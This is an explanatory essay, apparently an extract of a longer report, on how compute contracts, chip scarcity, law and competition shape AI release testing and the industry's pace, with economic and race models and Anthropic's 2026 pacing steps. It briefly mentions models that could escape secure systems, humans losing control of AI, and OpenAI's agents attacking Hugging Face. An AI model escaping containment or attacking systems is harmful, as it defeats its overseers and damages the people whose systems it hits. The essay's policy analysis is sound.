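The restricted release of Mythos Preview raises a similar question. Anthropic was rationing its existing models at the time, so it would have struggled to offer a large new one to everybody. The security risk alone justified the restriction, but Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model because it was short of compute.

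A limited release is easier for a company to accept when chips are scarce. The company can serve a few customers who pay well, learn how they use the model and keep testing it. A company with spare chips gets the same safety benefit from a limited release, but leaves those chips unused.

### Scarce chips, idle chips and testing

Spare computing capacity makes tests cheaper to run but makes waiting to release more expensive, so a company with idle chips may run many tests at once and finish quickly. It might then miss problems that experts find only after weeks, yet it would look more careful than before if judged only by the number of tests it ran.

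When chips are scarce, safety work has to compete for them with customers and research. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very powerful AI. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team did long-term research rather than release tests, but the case shows how easily safety work can lose chips to other uses.

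A chip shortage probably affects automated release tests less because they need so little compute. The 141,000 test runs, for example, needed little even if we assume a high price per run. Independent testers are more vulnerable to a shortage because they don't have a large pool of chips that they can divert to testing.

A company may also be unable to use spare chips to test a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warns that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company needs secure systems that the model can't escape, and building them takes engineers and time.

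### A model of who gives up the compute

Gan's economic model covers safety work on a larger scale. In his main scenario, an AI company gives 50% of its compute to research that makes models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan labels these shares as assumed, and they weren't measured at any company.

The model assumes that extra compute helps safety research less and less, as it does other research. Half of the learning about safety continues without any compute set aside for it, for example because staff study models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share that safety research receives. If that share is *s* percent, learning proceeds at this multiple of its normal pace:

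½ + ½ × √(*s*/5)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%. If the extra five percentage points come from the customers' share, the value of the service customers receive falls by about 6%. If they come from capabilities research, the company finishes an 18-month period of rapid progress about 18 days later.

Gan asks whether customers or research should give up compute. The answer depends on how much of the research compute could serve customers once the research ends. In his main case, customers should give it up. But if research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, taking it from research harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, which puts it above that threshold.

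If a company can take compute for safety from its research, it doesn't have to turn away the customers whose payments cover its computing commitments. It may release its next model a little later, but it loses little income in the short term.

Gan's model also estimates how much safety research could reduce the chance of humans losing control of AI. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on risk judgments that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations of the argument rather than predictions of the danger.

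The model can't show how long a company will choose to test, because a regulator sets the shares, the company has no profit motive of its own, and safety research produces general knowledge instead of a decision about one AI model. But the model does include a benefit of waiting that extra chips can't replace, since half of the learning depends only on time.

### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to assess or disclose risks, but none sets a minimum number of days for testing.

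The EU's AI Act has the strongest requirement. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

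California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside testers. A company could comply after a short test, as long as its own plan allowed one and it described the test honestly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

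New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A $1 million penalty would hardly influence the invented company, which loses about $12 million for each day it delays a release while 30 units stand idle. The largest EU fine, 3% of annual revenue, would matter more. If the company sold all its compute, its annual revenue would be $14.4 billion and the fine would be $432 million, more than it would lose from a month's delay.

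Most other limits are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies can change these frameworks themselves. In September 2026, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

### Deadlines in drug approval

Research on medicines offers some evidence of what happens when a deadline limits safety checks. A 1992 US law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deciding most applications by a deadline.

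Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before its review deadlines. The odds that a company later had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Drugs approved just before the deadlines were also more likely to receive a serious safety warning later. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal.

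One explanation is that reviewers approved some drugs before answering every question. Another is that difficult applications took longer to review, so riskier drugs tended to reach the deadline. The study looked at approval dates, which the FDA did not choose at random.

Deadlines could be more harmful at AI companies than at the FDA because an AI company decides whether to release its own product and earns money from it, whereas the FDA doesn't earn money from a drug's sales. But they could also be less harmful, because an AI company can often add safeguards or withdraw a model within hours, while a drug may already have harmed patients before anyone notices the problem.

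The comparison suggests looking for releases that companies tied to a particular date, such as GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had planned that model's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A compute contract sets payment dates, not release dates, but managers who need more revenue before a large payment may promise a launch to investors or customers. OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra's October launch partly because it had not publicly promised a date.

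## From one company's pressure to the pace of the whole industry

A company that releases a model early can push its rivals to do the same, including rivals with no large computing contracts. Suppliers and customers can add to the pressure. But AI companies can't all keep their chips busy by taking customers from one another, and many businesses are slow to adopt AI. In November 2026, Anthropic showed that a company with enormous computing commitments can slow down on its own, though only a little.

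### How rivals pass the pressure on

Suppose two companies each have 100 units of compute under take-or-pay contracts and sell 70 of them for $12 million a month each. Both have a new model ready and could test it for another month. If one releases now and the other waits, customers using 15 units switch to the new model. If both release now, nobody switches. Skipping the extra month costs a company an average of $50 million in later failures.

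If its rival releases now, a company that also releases keeps sales worth $180 million (15 × $12 million). Subtracting the $50 million leaves it $130 million better off than if it had waited. If its rival waits, releasing still leaves it $130 million better off than waiting. Both companies therefore release, neither wins any customers, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited.

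Suppose the second company has no long contract and rents only the units it needs, at $8 million each. If it lost customers using 15 units, it would stop renting those units, so it would lose only $60 million. It would still gain by matching its rival's release, but only $10 million. Rivalry can therefore spread the pressure to a company with no fixed bill, but that company has less reason to match the release.

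A company needs spare chips to serve the customers it wins. If the first company had already sold all 100 units, it would have no room for customers using another 15, and its rival would have less to fear from an early release. A chip shortage can therefore weaken this kind of competition.

The pressure can also start at a company without large computing commitments. Perplexity rented the computing for its free subscriptions in India, yet it offered them months before Google and OpenAI offered theirs.

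### Pressure from suppliers and customers

Suppliers earn more when AI companies use more compute, and some offer these companies money to grow. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic funding that depends on capacity and revenue milestones. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells compute to both, so it can profit whichever of them wins a customer.

However, none of the published conditions includes a release date. During a shortage, a supplier can also sell its chips to someone else and has little reason to favour the customer that will use them fastest. Suppliers would have more reason to push AI companies to grow if many data centres stood half empty.

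Business customers add to the pressure to release better models soon, because many can switch models easily. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because its models had fallen behind in practical quality.

But frequent updates don't always please customers, as Anthropic's run of unpopular Opus models shows. Businesses also have to check that their own software still behaves as expected with each new model.

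### Why the companies can't all fill their chips

If the two companies in the example each have 30 idle units, one can fill its chips by taking customers from the other, which would then have 60 idle units. Both can fill their chips only if total demand grows by 43%, from 140 units to 200.

Demand for Anthropic's models has grown much faster than that. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much. If both figures cover the same period and customers, existing customers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the revenue. Some of them may have moved spending from a rival, but growth on this scale must also include a lot of new use.

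Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers spending over $100,000, according to Huxiu. These figures measure spending, not how useful the AI was, so a business that pays for an agent's failed attempt counts the same as one that pays for a success.

Official surveys measure how many businesses use AI at all, so a business that uses one AI tool in one department counts the same as one that runs most of its work through agents. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

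The wording of a survey question also affects how much AI use it measures. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%. Much of that rise probably came from the new wording.

Cost is another limit. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios reported the same week that some companies were looking at cheaper models or choosing more carefully which tasks to use AI for.

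The Bain survey was about savings, so it may miss companies that use AI to do new things. Businesses also kept spending despite their doubts. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter after the survey came out.

A business also needs time to connect an agent to its data, decide what the agent may do and learn when to trust it. Releasing a new model every ten weeks does little to speed this up. AI companies with spare chips may therefore find it easier to sell more to programmers and other heavy users than to win over businesses that have barely started using agents.

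### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early model of how competition can weaken safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets nothing.

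A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. If they know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead over the second team ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.4 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If the teams minded losing half as much, the leader would choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

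The paper finds that extra teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

The model does not include computing contracts, but they could plausibly affect a company's safety level in two ways. A company that couldn't pay its bill if it lost would be more afraid of losing, which raises *e*. The contract would also give it more compute, which could increase its lead. If *e* rose from 0.5 to 1 and the lead doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.8. But if every company bought more compute, nobody's lead would grow, and the contracts would only raise *e*.

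The model fits ordinary product releases poorly because it assumes one race with one winner. In today's market, companies that fall behind can often catch up within months.

### A shared danger and a private prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI increasingly automates its own research. Each company chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the companies choose.

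A company that finishes the period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any of the three companies would destroy what all of them stand to gain. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the extra danger.

| | Companies race | One rule for all |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

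As in his model of safety research, Gan takes the illustrative racing figures from the AI Futures Project and assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research. He then works out how strong the contest for the prize must be for them to choose that share.

On the paper's danger scale, another month's delay at racing speed would reduce the total by 0.083. A company influenced only by impatience and the shared danger would refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the total by less than 0.0075. The contest has to account for the other nine-tenths of the 0.083. If companies don't race this hard, the prize may matter much less.

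If a company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 25%, it finishes only about four months later, because extra research compute has diminishing returns and total compute keeps growing. By the same formula, the company would have to cut that share to about 0.06% to stretch the period to 69 months.

That would leave almost 95% of compute for customers, up from 45%. Gan's model leaves income from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so it can't show whether they could sell that much. If they had take-or-pay contracts, they would owe the full bill whether or not they sold the extra compute, which would give them a strong reason to get more people using their existing models. A limit on research could therefore slow the development of new models while speeding up the spread of existing ones.

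Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model with a bleaker result, in which making a catastrophe worse does not slow the race. The catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally, so the harm cancels out when a company decides whether to deploy first. This result depends on the loser getting almost nothing even if there is no catastrophe.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. Events in 2026 count slightly against this. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, though the pauses were short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack as one of his two reasons for proposing a slower pace.

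### Competition that makes products safer

Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide whether to add their own safety training, and finally how much to sell.

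If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the loss, not the provider. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its competitors. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from this, since other agencies lose that business. Firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

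The provider has a weaker incentive. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider gets back only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may spend too little on that training.

Tsoy does not consider computing commitments, but any spare chips they leave could encourage a company to make its products more reliable. If the agencies in Tsoy's set-up pay by the token and use the model more when it causes fewer accidents, safety training brings in more revenue. A provider with idle chips can serve the extra use at little cost, so it gains more from that training than a provider that must rent more compute.

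This result covers everyday mistakes that firms notice and pay for. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which are central to the race models, and includes no reward for releasing first. So it can't show whether the provider would delay a release to finish its safety training.

Companies may also compete for staff through their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many people joined the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also pushes other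 companies to race towards superintelligence.

### How far Anthropic will slow down alone

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps to slow how quickly AI companies' models become more capable. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step by itself, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, required the whole industry to take part and, in some cases, the government's support. The third was coordination between countries.

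Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus the next month. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept the evaluators but would slow down in other ways only if its competitors did too.

On November 30, five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic went further and delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It also began moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay.

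Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic will therefore wait about a sixth to a quarter as long.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude, over which the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei, by contrast, called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

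Anthropic took these steps despite computing commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is good evidence that such commitments don't force a company to keep releasing models. Its shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors will accept over a longer period.

The training delay cost Anthropic little at first, however, because it had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier and kept selling its existing models. It must still pay for its chips during the delay, but it can use many of them for customers or other research. The delay will cost more if a competitor releases a better model in the spring and Anthropic has no comparable model to offer.

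Anthropic is also better protected from impatient shareholders than most companies. Its co-founders control 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder votes, according to its prospectus. By law, the company must weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. A company without these protections might find it harder to announce a delay two weeks after selling shares to the public.

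### Slowing down together

An agreement to wait would remove the fear of losing customers to a faster rival. In the earlier example, each company would be $50 million better off if both waited.

Companies that joined the agreement would still have idle chips and computing bills to pay. If a new model would attract enough first-time customers to fill 30 idle units, a company would give up $360 million by waiting a month, even if all its rivals waited too. The companies with the most idle chips would therefore have the strongest reason to stay out of the agreement or break it.

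Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. According to Parekh, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia could lose sales if its customers slowed down, though Huang may have had other reasons.

On September 29, Nvidia and five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. One company's restraint helps, but much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

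US antitrust law makes a stronger agreement risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements between competitors to hold back products. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint quotes both men and relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

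To win, the consumers need to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders held the same opinion. A company may legally copy a rival's early release or delay, as long as it decides for itself, but it can't safely exchange promises with rivals to wait. Without such a promise, each company in the example risks losing $180 million in sales if it waits first.

Lawyers disagree about how much the companies may legally do together. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on a launch date.

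Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic wants to help set the pace of a race it is winning.

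The suspicion is reasonable, because companies can profit from delaying releases together even when customers would rather have the new model now. In the example, the companies' whole gain comes from avoiding failures. In a real agreement, some of the gain could come from keeping prices high or keeping newcomers out, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

A legal limit would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need to make promises to each other. Its effect on idle chips would depend on what it limited. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, but a company could still sell the model during that time and keep its chips busy. He also wants government or licensed testers to be able to block a release, which would cost a company with idle chips far more than the wait would.
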